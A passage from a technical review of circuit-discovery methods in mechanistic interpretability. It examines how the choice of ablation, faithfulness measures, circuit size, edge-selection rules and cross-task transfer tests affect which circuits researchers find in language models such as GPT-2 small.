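Whether the circuit needs that edge depends on the ablation. Resampling replaces the edge's signal with the signal from another string, such as z, w, w, y, x. The letters are different, but the head uses only the positions from this edge, and those are the same in both strings. The output doesn't change, so the circuit doesn't need the edge. Zero ablation deletes the positions, so the head can no longer select the letters to average, and the circuit does need the edge.

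Conmy and colleagues counted this edge as part of the true circuit, which is correct under zero ablation. But the three discovery methods they tested all used resampling or an approximation of it, and none fully recovered the circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted all three methods to work on edges and judged them against the circuit that is correct under resampling, which all three recovered perfectly. The methods had seemed to fail because they were first judged by a different ablation from the one they used.

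Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts has no best circuit until someone specifies the ablation and the output measure, because the ablation partly defines the task. They recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes GPT-2 small produce a name at all, and mean ablation if it should explain only how the model chooses between names.

The recommendation of zero ablation is sound for compiled models but less secure for trained ones, because zeros also disturb components that have merely adapted to a constant input. A circuit found with zero ablation may contain both the edges that lead the model to predict a name and edges that only keep later layers within their normal range. Miller and colleagues' other advice is easier to follow. They recommend testing a circuit made of edges with edge ablation, and testing it at specific token positions if the circuit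 specifies them.

### Whether the score picks the better circuit

If different ablations define different tasks for a circuit, two faithfulness scores can disagree without either being wrong. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a stronger criticism in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asking whether a faithfulness score can rank one circuit above another of the same size even when the second reproduces the model's behaviour better.

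Their score F is the negative of the KL divergence between the full model and the circuit, so higher is better. They compute it on 100 prompts under resampling, mean or zero ablation. As a measure of behaviour they use Q, the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the full model on 100 other prompts. For Q they always use resampling, with signals from three different donor prompts for each test prompt. If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W the one with the lower, the score misranks the pair when

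Q(B) > Q(W) and F(W) > F(B)

The behavioural loss is Q(B) − Q(W), in percentage points. (On Greater-Than, the year-completion task from the previous section, Q is the share of valid completions instead of agreement with the model.)

Geng and colleagues used fourteen tasks. Four use pretrained language models: indirect objects, Greater-Than, Python documentation and acronyms. The other ten use small semi-synthetic transformers with known mechanisms, taken from the InterpBench benchmark. Each task had a reference circuit from earlier work or from the benchmark, and they obtained competing circuits of the same size in two ways. For the controlled edits, they replaced some of the reference circuit's components, from a single one up to 75% of them, with components from outside the circuit. For the discovered circuits, they ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a mask-learning method called Edge-SP 30 times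 each on every task.

The next table gives results for discovered circuits in the four pretrained-model tasks. Each pair is two circuits that the same method found for the same task. The figures are the share of pairs misranked and, in brackets, the average behavioural loss among those pairs.

| Discovery method | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
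| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

Random guessing would misrank about half the pairs, so several of these rates are poor. When resampling misranks a pair, however, the circuit with the higher score has, on average, only one or two percentage points less agreement than the other. In the InterpBench models, resampling misranked between 2.5% and 16.2% of discovered pairs, and the average loss of agreement was below half a point.

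Zero ablation led to much worse misranking in the controlled edits. On Greater-Than, the share of misranked pairs of edited circuits rose from 4.4% under resampling to 53.4% under zero ablation, and the average loss rose from 1.21 to 25.52 points. In one InterpBench model, the edited circuit ranked above the known mechanism in 71.7% of comparisons under zero ablation, with an average loss of 61 points. But zero ablation isn't always the worst choice. On indirect objects, more pairs of edited circuits were misranked under mean ablation than under zero ablation (24.7% against 19.5%), though the losses were smaller.

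Other output measures gave similar rates. For discovered circuits in the pretrained models under resampling, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs, logit difference 16.4% and probability difference 17.6%. These rates are not fully comparable, because Geng and colleagues always treat a larger logit or probability difference as better, even when it exceeds the full model's.

### How much misranking proves

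Q is a debatable standard for which circuit is "better", because it comes from an ablated run, just as F does. When F uses zero ablation and Q uses resampling, a misranked pair is one that the two ablations rank differently, and the definition always treats the resampling ranking as correct. Miller and colleagues' compiled model shows how the rankings can differ without either being mistaken. Suppose two circuits are limited to the same number of edges, and only one includes an edge for the position signal. That circuit has an advantage under zero ablation, but under resampling the edge is wasted, and the circuit's Q may be lower. The 53.4% for Greater-Than therefore shows that zero ablation and resampling rank circuits very differently, but not that the circuits ranked higher under zero ablation are further from the mechanism.

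Geng and colleagues offer some support for Q. The ten known mechanisms in InterpBench reach between 97% and 100%, and Q generally falls as edits replace more of a reference circuit. They also acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism. For Python documentation, even the reference circuit matches the model's answer only 34% of the time, so the "better" circuit in that task is often still poor.

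Under resampling, F and Q come from the same kind of run, so the results avoid the clash between ablations. The two metrics still differ because F compares whole distributions and Q compares only top answers. Suppose the model gives two names probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, while one circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51 and another gives them 0.95 and 0.05. The first circuit changes the top answer but has a KL divergence of only 0.007, while the second keeps the answer but has a divergence of 0.69. The first therefore scores better on F and the second on Q, and most people would agree with F's ranking. Geng and colleagues accept that small shifts near a tie can flip an answer in this way, so they ask whether the resulting losses are substantial.

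Under resampling, most misrankings are small. Among misranked pairs of discovered circuits in the pretrained models, the median loss was 0.67 points. For a task with one answer per prompt, Q is computed from 300 answers, so this is a difference of two answers and could easily reverse on another hundred prompts. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs had a loss of 5 points or more, compared with 506 of 2,192 under zero ablation. Losses this large were more common for the controlled edits under resampling (333 of 2,879 cases), but those edits include heavily altered circuits that a discovery method would be unlikely to return.

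A researcher choosing between two circuits from the same method can therefore rely on resampling to avoid most large losses in agreement, but not to pick the better circuit when the two are close. A circuit chosen with zero ablation is much less likely to also be the better one under resampling.

### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to context distortion, their term for how ablation changes the conditions in which a circuit works. The components inside the circuit still compute as usual, but ablation replaces many of their inputs with values from another prompt, averages or zeros. One circuit may be less disrupted by these altered inputs than another and so score higher, even if the other is closer to what the model normally does.

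Resampling has this problem too. Each replacement signal occurs naturally on the prompt it came from, but a head may receive one signal from a sentence about Mary and John and another from a sentence about Alice and Bob. The full model never processes such a mixture.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) confirms that many kinds of intervention often push a model's internal signals away from their natural distribution. It classifies this divergence as harmless or pernicious depending on how the rest of the network responds. A critic of an intervention therefore has to show both that the signals are unusual and that they affect the conclusion, which here is the ranking of two circuits.

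To test this, Geng and colleagues took 100 misranked pairs of circuits from their discovery experiment. They required a loss of at least 0.5 points and a wrong ranking on both sets of prompts. Half the pairs came from resampling and a quarter each from mean and zero ablation. The test had four steps:

1. Group the edges missing from either circuit by the component that receives them.
2. Choose some of these groups at random and restore their signals to the values they have in the full model on the same clean prompt. Leave every other replacement as it was.
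3. Compute F for both circuits again and check whether the ranking has reversed. Try ten selections at each of five levels, from 80% of the groups down to 5%.
4. Check any successful selection on the held-out prompts.

At least one selection reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 from resampling. Some successful restorations were small. At the 5% level, 60 cases reversed, typically after the researchers restored the inputs to a single component, with a median of 17 edges.

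The replacement signals clearly affect the ranking, and the check on held-out prompts makes it unlikely that the reversals depend on a few particular prompts. But the experiment's main weakness is that Geng and colleagues tried restoration only on misranked pairs, so they don't know how often it would reverse a correct ranking. If two circuits have similar scores, many changes to their inputs might swap their order in either direction. The reversals would then be evidence that close rankings are fragile, but not that the full model's signals correct them. They also ran no matched random controls and didn't test whether it matters which edges they restore.

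Another difficulty with the broader restorations is that the restored signals come from the full model on the clean prompt, so they may contain the information the circuit is supposed to compute. When 80% of the groups carry such signals, the score partly measures the full model. Geng and colleagues therefore present restoration as a diagnosis, not a new way to score circuits. A simple next step would be to run the same search on correctly ranked pairs. If their rankings reversed much less often, the case for context distortion would be considerably stronger.

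### Better replacement values

A similar worry had already led Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, to look for a less disruptive replacement. They distinguish two ways ablation can harm a model's output. Deletion removes information the model needed. Spoofing inserts information that misleads it, either because the model treats the prompt as a different one or because the new signal conflicts with signals from the rest of the network. Researchers who want to measure a component's importance care about deletion, but their measurement includes both effects.

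Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least harm on average:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L(M(x, a), M(x)) ]

Here M(x) is the full model's output on prompt x, M(x, a) is its output when the component is set to a, L measures the difference between the two outputs (KL divergence in the circuit experiments), and E is the average over the task's prompts. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent.

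They prove that no replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less harm on average than the best constant. A random replacement, such as the signal from an unrelated prompt, does the average of the harms that its possible values would do, and that average can't be lower than the harm from the best single value. Zero and the mean are themselves constants, so they can't beat the best constant either. All these replacements delete the same information, so any harm beyond the minimum must come from spoofing.

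The proof doesn't cover patching from a paired corrupted prompt, since that signal does depend on the clean prompt. (Li and Janson call this counterfactual ablation and use "resample" for signals from an unrelated prompt of the same task.)

The excess harm was large. For the median component of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of the loss when patching from an unrelated prompt, and 88.9% of the loss when patching from a paired prompt. This supports the common preference for paired prompts, which share most of their words, so the patched activations conflict less with the rest of the run.

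The differences persist for whole circuits. Li and Janson searched for the best circuit under each ablation. At 1,000 edges, the loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than with paired prompts, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with unrelated prompts. They also found that, under optimal ablation, the hand-found indirect-object circuit is fairly close to the best circuit of its size, which has a 29% lower loss. Under the other ablations, smaller circuits had losses 84–85% lower than the hand-found one.

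They take this as evidence for their method, because careful human analysis had presumably identified the important components. This is plausible but not conclusive, because the circuit found by hand failed the hardest of Wang and colleagues' own completeness tests.

Optimal ablation has a practical drawback, since the best constants depend on which other edges are missing. Li and Janson therefore learn the constants and the circuit together, which ACDC and EAP can't do. Mueller and colleagues instead learn one constant for each component in advance and use them during circuit discovery. This takes much less compute, but a constant that works best when one component is missing may not work best when thousands of edges are missing.

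Learned constants could also inflate a circuit's score by adjusting the components inside it to suit the typical prompt. Zhang and colleagues' results give some reason for concern. GPT-2 small makes mistakes on only 884 of 100,000 prompts in the indirect-object task, and they checked how often each circuit reproduces those mistakes. The hand-found circuit scores 0.906 under optimal ablation but reproduces only 10.0% of them. Under resampling, it scores 0.644 and reproduces 40.6%. Seven of the eight circuits in the first table reproduced fewer mistakes under optimal ablation than under resampling.

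The constants minimise the average difference from the model, and prompts that the model gets wrong barely affect that average on this task. But part of the contrast arises because a circuit that makes more errors will match more of the model's errors by chance, and under resampling the hand-found circuit also fails on about 9% of the prompts that the model gets right. Still, the lowest average loss evidently doesn't guarantee the closest match on unusual prompts.

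Researchers can also design a measurement that depends less on the replacement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does this for backup heads like those in the indirect-object circuit, by measuring a head's effect while other heads are already ablated, which is when backup heads matter. The paper scored two rankings on how well they identify the backup heads in GPT-2 small, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A ranking based on ablating one head at a time varied from 0.603 with zeros as the replacement to 0.753 with means. The conditional ranking stayed between 0.941 and 0.974 whether the replacement was zeros, means, resampled signals or random noise.

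## Choosing a circuit size and reporting the whole curve

A faithfulness score means little without the circuit's size, even after researchers choose an output measure and an ablation. A circuit that keeps every edge is the full model, so it always scores 1, and the empty circuit always scores 0. Most discovery methods rank the edges, so they can produce a series of circuits between these extremes. Plotting their scores against their sizes gives a faithfulness curve, but many papers report only one point on it.

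### Thresholds and fixed sizes

Researchers often set a target score and report the smallest circuit that reaches it. Hanna and colleagues aimed for 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its edges, or about 325 to 650 edges in GPT-2 small. They tested circuits of 30 to 100 edges in steps of 10, then went up to 1,000 in steps of 100. If none of these was faithful, they went on to 2,000.

The 85% target is still in use. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for the circuit that makes a model continue "The bridge was inspected by the" with a person and "The bridge was flooded by the" with a thing. Their output measure is the average logit of 400 or more person nouns minus that of a similar number of inanimate nouns. Starting from 30 edges, they took the smallest circuit that scored at least 85%. Qwen 3 4B needed 1.74% of its edges, while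 GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B needed 7–13%. They conclude that animacy is less localised than other behaviours with known circuits.

This conclusion may be right, but the size of a circuit at a threshold depends on the search method as well as the model. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on the indirect-object task, EAP-IG needed 6,498 edges to reach 0.85, and Edge Pruning needed fewer than 270. The size of the circuit found at a threshold is therefore only an upper bound on the number of edges a behaviour needs. Punzo and colleagues used EAP-IG, so another method might find much smaller animacy circuits. Their 85% target also comes from a different test than Hanna and colleagues' 85% target. Punzo and colleagues ran the corrupted prompt and restored clean signals on the circuit's edges, whereas Hanna and colleagues ran the clean prompt and corrupted everything outside the circuit.

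The other common practice is to compare circuits at one fixed size. Rai and colleagues use 5% of the edges throughout their main experiments. This makes comparisons fairer, but the circuits vary in how much they explain. With EAP-IG, the 5% circuits for Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.06 on indirect objects, 0.92 on addition, 0.74 on completing a repeated sequence and 0.60 on recalling which object is in which box. Across their three models, five of the nine combinations of model and task scored below 0.80, the lowest threshold commonly used.

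Percentages also hide large differences in the number of edges. Rai and colleagues put their 7- and 8-billion-parameter models at roughly a million edges each:

| Share of edges | GPT-2 small | Model with a million edges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 325 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 1,625 | 50,000 |
| 20% | 6,498 | 200,000 |
| 50% | 16,246 | 500,000 |

A person could examine a 32-edge circuit one edge at a time, but not a 50,000-edge one. If the aim is an explanation that someone can read, the number of edges in the circuit matters more than the percentage of the model's edges it includes, but papers should give both.

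### Measuring the area under the curve

A single threshold or size can favour one discovery method over another. Mueller and colleagues therefore score each method over many sizes. Their benchmark has two summary measures, for the two aims of finding components that improve performance and explaining everything the model does. If f(C_k) is the faithfulness score of a circuit C_k that keeps a proportion k of the edges, then

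CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and 0 is best.

No one can test every possible size, so the benchmark tests ten: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. It then applies the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the areas.

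Suppose a method's circuits score 0.4 at 1% of the edges, 0.8 at 5%, 1.1 at 20% and, necessarily, 1.0 at 100%. Starting from 0 for the empty circuit, the areas are:

| Range of sizes | Added to CPR | Added to CMD |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1% | 0.0020 | 0.0080 |
| 1–5% | 0.0240 | 0.0160 |
| 5–20% | 0.1425 | 0.0225 |
| 20–100% | 0.8400 | 0.0400 |
| Total | 1.0085 | 0.0865 |

(The CMD column applies the rule to the distances from 1 at the tested sizes. The line from 0.8 to 1.1 crosses 1 on the way, so the exact area between the lines is slightly smaller, and the total would be 0.0765.)

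If the circuit at 20% scored 1.0 instead of 1.1, CPR would fall from 1.0085 to 0.961, which is worse, and CMD would fall from 0.0865 to 0.039, which is better. Outperforming the model improves CPR but worsens CMD, because CMD includes the excess as error.

CPR and CMD both depend mostly on large circuits. In the original example, sizes above 20% contribute 83% of CPR and 46% of CMD. If the circuit at 1%, a size researchers care about, failed completely and scored 0 instead of 0.4, each measure would worsen by only 0.01, about a fifth of the effect of the small overshoot at 20%.

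The ten benchmark sizes produce the same imbalance. Under the trapezoidal rule, the six sizes up to 5% together have 7.4% of the weight, while the 50% circuit alone has 40%. The full model has another 25% and scores 1 whatever the method. Random edges therefore have a CPR of about 0.25, the value for a method that recovers nothing at 50% and everything at 100%.

Mueller and colleagues illustrate the two measures on a plot with a logarithmic size axis, where small circuits take up most of the width. But the formulas integrate over k, not its logarithm, so the areas visible on the plot don't match the values of the measures. A researcher interested mainly in small circuits could average over the logarithm of the size instead. Between 1% and 100%, the example curve averages 1.02 on a linear axis and 0.86 on a logarithmic one.

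This weighting can hide large differences between methods. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that the faithfulness of EAP and EAP-IG circuits levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits built from true patching effects on the logit difference quickly passed 0.8. That gap matters to anyone who wants a circuit of a few hundred edges, but a shortfall of 0.4 at every benchmark size up to 2% adds only 0.014 to CMD. On the benchmark's version of this task, the three methods have nearly identical CMDs of 0.02 to 0.03.

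### The benchmark's rankings

EAP-IG performed best on average on both measures. The next table gives results for the three combinations of model and task on which Mueller and colleagues could run all the main methods. In the multiple-choice task, the model reads a sentence such as "A box is brown" and picks the letter of the right colour.

| Method | CMD: indirect object, GPT-2 small | CMD: indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | CMD: multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | CPR: indirect object, GPT-2 small | CPR: indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | CPR: multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
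|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 2.28 | 1.19 | 0.92 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 1.20 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 2.01 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.82 | 1.58 | 0.78 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| Node attribution with integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
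| Information flow routes | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

The inputs version of EAP-IG, Hanna and colleagues' original, blends the clean and corrupted token vectors. The activations version blends the signals in each layer separately and takes longer. Uniform gradient sampling, Li and Janson's method, learns a mask over the edges. The information flow routes method runs no interventions and keeps an edge if the sending component's output closely resembles the receiving component's input.

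The most surprising result is that patching each edge does so poorly on Qwen-2.5, even though it measures exactly what EAP and EAP-IG estimate. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They used fewer prompts for this method because it is so slow, and the effect of ablating an edge alone may not predict its effect when thousands of others are also ablated. Uniform gradient sampling considers many edges at once, but it wasn't the best method overall either.

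Node attribution does badly partly because of how the benchmark counts size. Including a whole component adds all of its outgoing edges to the circuit's size, and including a single neuron (one dimension of the output vector) adds the matching fraction of them. Circuits made of nodes therefore can't be as small as circuits made of edges.

The scores also favour methods that use the same ablation as the benchmark, which always patches in signals from a paired corrupted prompt. On GPT-2 small, EAP's CMD was 0.03 when it used these signals to find the circuit, but 0.28 when it used averages and 0.29 when it used learned constants.

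Mueller and colleagues also compared methods on a small six-layer transformer trained to use a known circuit for the indirect-object task. They measured how often each method scored an edge in the known circuit above one outside it. The activations version of EAP-IG did so 81% of the time and EAP with mean ablation 78%. The inputs version of EAP-IG, which had the best curves on average, did so only 71% of the time, no better than information flow routes. One small model is weak evidence about which method is best in general, but this result is a reason not to assume that the method with the best curve also finds the most accurate set of edges.

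Entries to the benchmark's 2025 competition improved somewhat on these results. In 2026, Wu and colleagues introduced conductance-based EAP (CEAP). EAP-IG gives equal weight to the gradient at each step between the corrupted and clean inputs, while CEAP weights it by how far the edge's signal moves during that step. In GPT-2 XL, CEAP reached low error with smaller circuits on nearly all the subject-verb agreement templates, but results on indirect objects and Greater-Than were inconclusive. CEAP's clearer advantage is that its chosen edges change less when researchers draw a new sample of prompts.

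Wu and colleagues explain why more principled edge scores don't reliably give better curves. Both methods compute their scores while the whole model moves from the corrupted to the clean input. In the finished circuit, the excluded edges stay at their corrupted values, so the remaining signals no longer follow the paths the scores depend on.

### How the selection rule shapes the curve

A list of edge scores doesn't determine a circuit, because researchers still have to choose a rule for selecting edges. The simplest is to take the n edges with the highest scores. These may not form a connected path from input to output, and edges without such a path can't carry any information from the prompt to the answer. A greedy search avoids part of this problem:

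1. Start with the model's final output as the only component in the circuit.
2. Among the edges that lead into a component already in the circuit, add the one with the highest score, together with the component it comes from.
3. Repeat until the circuit has n edges.

Every edge chosen this way has a path to the output, though not necessarily one from the input. Hanna and colleagues found that greedy search gave more faithful circuits than taking the top n edges by absolute score. Mueller and colleagues needed greedy search only for information flow routes, where the scores of all the edges into a component add up to 1 and so can't be compared between components. For every other method, they took the top n edges. A difference between two published curves may therefore come from the selection rule, even if both papers scored edges the same way.

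The choice between signed and absolute scores can matter far more. Mueller and colleagues select edges with the highest signed scores to compute CPR and those with the largest absolute scores to compute CMD, so a method's two figures describe different circuits. On the indirect-object task in Gemma-2 2B, EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.70 and a CMD of 0.04. The circuits selected by signed score therefore had an average faithfulness of 3.7 across sizes, and their average distance from 1 was at least 2.7. When the same edge scores were ranked by absolute value, the average distance was only 0.04.

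Signed selection can also do about as poorly as random selection. This happened on indirect objects in Qwen-2.5, where EAP's signed circuits had a CPR of 0.27. Its absolute circuits had a CMD of 0.16, which means their average faithfulness was at least 0.84. Absolute scores are the better choice for explaining the model's behaviour, including its errors, but the CPR column doesn't describe the circuits they select.

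After selecting edges, Hanna and colleagues prune the circuit. They remove any component that has no incoming edge or no outgoing edge in the circuit, along with its remaining edges, and repeat until nothing more can go. A component with no outgoing edge can't affect the answer. A component with no incoming edge receives only corrupted signals, so its output is the same as on the corrupted prompt, and keeping it in the circuit makes no difference. (This holds when the replacements come from a corrupted prompt. A head that receives only averages doesn't necessarily output its own average, so under mean ablation pruning can change the score.)

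On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits at 100 and 200 edges contained so many heads without incoming edges that pruning removed everything. The circuits remained completely unfaithful until the target reached 1,000 edges. The other methods gave a high score to the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP block, which a faithful circuit for this task needs. Many of the edges in EAP's 200-edge circuit may therefore have mattered in the full model even though the circuit scored 0, because they could have no effect without a connection to the input.

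Pruning can leave a circuit with fewer edges than its target. With a target of 1,000 edges on this task, EAP kept 807 and EAP-IG kept 916, or 970 with KL divergence. Wu and colleagues set a target of 826 edges for individual prompts, and two of the resulting circuits had 712 and 754. A curve should therefore show the number of edges left after pruning, and a comparison at one fixed size should state whether that size is the target or the number left.

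### Scores that get worse as circuits grow

Faithfulness can both rise and fall as a circuit grows, so a larger circuit does not always match the model better. One cause is overshoot, where a circuit gains most of the helpful edges before the harmful ones. Its score then rises above 1 and must fall back to 1 as the remaining edges are added. Selecting edges by signed score makes overshoot more likely because it leaves the harmful edges until last.

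Single prompts can vary much more sharply. The unfaithfulness U of Wu and colleagues' prompt 78, for example, rose from 0.267 at 31 edges to around 80 in larger circuits. Adding edges can bring a circuit closer to the model overall while moving it away at one prompt. Pessimistic unfaithfulness, written Ū, guards against lucky matches like the one at 31 edges, because it takes the worst U at a given size or any larger size the researchers tested. Here is an invented example:

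| Edges | U | Ū |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 400 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

A researcher who wants an error of at most 0.15 would choose the 50-edge circuit by the ordinary rule, but the 400-edge circuit by the pessimistic one. The same idea would improve the usual 85% threshold. Researchers could choose the smallest circuit that passes and for which every larger circuit they tested also passes, rather than the first one that passes.

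The correction assumes that larger circuits are closer to the model's real computation, even when their measured error is higher. Wu and colleagues argue this conceptually and have not measured it directly, although they find that error averaged over many prompts falls more steadily with size than error on a single prompt. The correction can also be too harsh, because one bad result at 2,000 edges raises the error of every smaller circuit, including any that capture the mechanism. It is therefore best to plot Ū alongside the original curve instead of replacing it.

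Averaging over prompts doesn't remove all the irregularity, because the result still depends on which prompts are in the test set. To estimate this effect, Rai and colleagues repeatedly drew two random samples, with replacement, from the same 200 test prompts and compared a 5% circuit's scores on them. They did this for 49 combinations of model and dataset. In the median case, 95% of the differences were at most 5.6 percentage points, but in the most variable case the limit was 21.9 points. If one circuit scores 0.84 with 300 edges and another scores 0.86 with 400, only the second passes a threshold of 0.85, but the difference between their scores may be due to the choice of prompts.

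### Size when circuits face other prompts

Circuit size also affects tests of transfer, in which researchers run a circuit found on one set of prompts on a different set. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit that reached 85% on each of their tasks, so the circuits varied in size. The circuit for naming a word's category was much larger than the others and scored 0.61 on naming a capital's country, while the capital-city circuit scored only 0.2 on naming a word's category. The larger circuit was also moderately faithful on subject-verb agreement and on choosing a pronoun for a profession, and Hanna and colleagues think its size is the likely reason.

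Differences in size also limit how much two circuits can overlap. If one has 500 edges and the other 2,000, their Jaccard overlap can't exceed 0.25, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. Rai and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing circuits at the same size, 5%.

When a circuit found on one kind of prompt scores poorly on another, its score at a single size isn't enough to explain why. Suppose it scores 0.3 on the second kind, while a circuit of the same size found on that kind scores 0.9. As both circuits grow, their scores must eventually meet at 1, because with 100% of the edges both are the full model. If the scores meet at 10% of the edges, the ranking from the first kind of prompt may just have placed a few necessary edges slightly too low. If they are still far apart at 50%, that ranking has edges that the second kind needs in its bottom half, which is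 much stronger evidence that the model handles the two kinds differently.

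## Testing whether one circuit combines several mechanisms

A circuit can score well at every size and still contain two unrelated computations, because the standard procedure averages each edge's attribution scores over all the prompts. Suppose a model handles task A with three edges and task B with three others. Each edge has an attribution score of 1 on its own task's prompts and 0 on the other task's. A circuit scores 1 on a task if it includes all three of that task's edges and 0 if it includes none. Assume for now that the model responds equally strongly to both kinds of prompt, so that every prompt has the same weight in the overall score. The result then depends on how the dataset mixes the tasks and how many edges the circuit may keep:

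| Prompts (A/B) | Average score, A's edges | Average score, B's edges | Edges kept | Score on A | Score on B | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 90/10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 90/10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

### Hidden unions and hidden omissions

In the 50/50 dataset, all six edges have an average attribution score of 0.5, and a six-edge circuit keeps both sets and scores 1 on everything. A different model that used all six edges on every prompt, each with an attribution score of 0.5, would produce the same averages, circuit and overall score. A researcher who sees only these results can't tell one six-edge mechanism from a hidden union of two three-edge mechanisms.

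In the 90/10 dataset, a three-edge circuit keeps only A's edges. It scores 0.9 overall and explains nothing about how the model handles B, which is a hidden omission. The usual stopping rule encourages this, since a researcher looking for the smallest circuit that scores at least 0.85 would stop at three edges and never add B's. (Averaging can also drop an edge that matters on every prompt. If an edge has a score of 1 on A's prompts and −1 on B's, its average in a balanced dataset is 0.)

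An omission is even easier to miss when the model responds more strongly to one task than to another. GPT-2 small's logit difference changes by 12.8 between the corrupted and clean prompts on Hanna and colleagues' capital-city task, but by only 3.8 on indirect objects. Suppose someone pooled these tasks, with 70% of the prompts about capitals, and found a circuit that recovered the full change on capitals and none of it on indirect objects. The circuit would score 0.89 under the ratio of means. The mean of ratios would give 0.70, which could at least suggest that something was missing.

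Scoring each task separately reveals an omission, because the three-edge circuit scores 1 on A and 0 on B. It doesn't reveal a union, because the six-edge circuit scores 1 on both tasks. To detect a union, researchers also need to find a circuit for each task alone and run it on the other task.

### Running one task's circuit on another task

Researchers call the result of such a run cross-task faithfulness, which is the usual faithfulness score for the circuit found on task A, but with m(C), m(∅) and m(G) all measured on task B. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) point out in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* that only the list of edges carries over from A. The clean and corrupted signals both come from B's prompts. In the toy example, each task's own circuit scores 1 on its own task and 0 on the other, while the mixed circuit scores 1 on both. These scores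 show that the mixed circuit is a union of two mechanisms, because if the tasks shared one mechanism, each task's circuit would also work on the other task.

Cross-task faithfulness depends on which circuit is tested on which task, whereas the overlap between two circuits is symmetric. Hanna and colleagues' word-category circuit scored 0.61 on the capital-cities task, but the capital-cities circuit scored only 0.2 on the word-category task. The Jaccard overlap between the two circuits' components is 0.58, so no formula based on that overlap alone could predict both scores. The circuits for two versions of the year-completion task, one about prices and one about number sequences, had a similar overlap of 0.64, and each worked well on the other's prompts.

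Across all the pairs of tasks Hanna and colleagues tested, overlap and cross-task faithfulness were strongly correlated (0.86 for components and 0.83 for edges), but mainly because circuits with almost no overlap don't transfer and nearly identical ones do. When circuits overlap partially, transfer depends on which edges they share. For example, the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-found indirect-object circuit had a faithfulness of 0. The researchers also tried a directional measure, the share of one circuit's components that the other contains. This captured the wide reach of the category circuit but exaggerated the similarity between other tasks.

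One-way transfer has several possible explanations. For example, the circuit that transfers may be larger, like the category circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Pythia-1.4B's circuits for copying rare words were correct on 92.1% of prompts with common words, while its circuits for copying common words were correct on only 71.7% of prompts with rare words. The rare-word circuits were somewhat larger, and the paper's other tests found no reliable evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently.

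Alternatively, one task's mechanism may include the other's. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compares circuits in protein language models, which process sequences of amino acids. The circuit for completing approximate repeats contained most of the components of the circuits for identical repeats, and its faithfulness on identical repeats was above 1. The researchers concluded that it captures the broader mechanism. This seems reasonable, but a union of separate mechanisms would give the same one-way pattern. In the toy example, the six-edge circuit works perfectly on A, while A's own circuit scores only 0.5 on the mixed dataset.

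### When transfer scores mislead

A circuit can score high on another task because it includes edges that its own task didn't need. Kisako and colleagues found that a circuit for spelling out "2 * 1 + 3" in words, containing 2.5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B, also calculated the answer reasonably well. They think a circuit of that size probably had room for edges unrelated to spelling. In results shown for Qwen3-8B, they instead used the smallest circuit that reached 0.85 on its own task, and the spelling circuits transferred less. The larger separation between arithmetic and language tasks remained at every circuit size they tried.

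A circuit can also get a higher transfer score by leaving out components that work against the right answer. When researchers select edges by absolute score, the circuit for task A should include A's harmful components but may well miss task B's. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), a later study by the same three researchers as the category example, acknowledges this problem. It accepts the limitation because a circuit that captures mainly the helpful parts of another task's mechanism is still evidence that the tasks are related.

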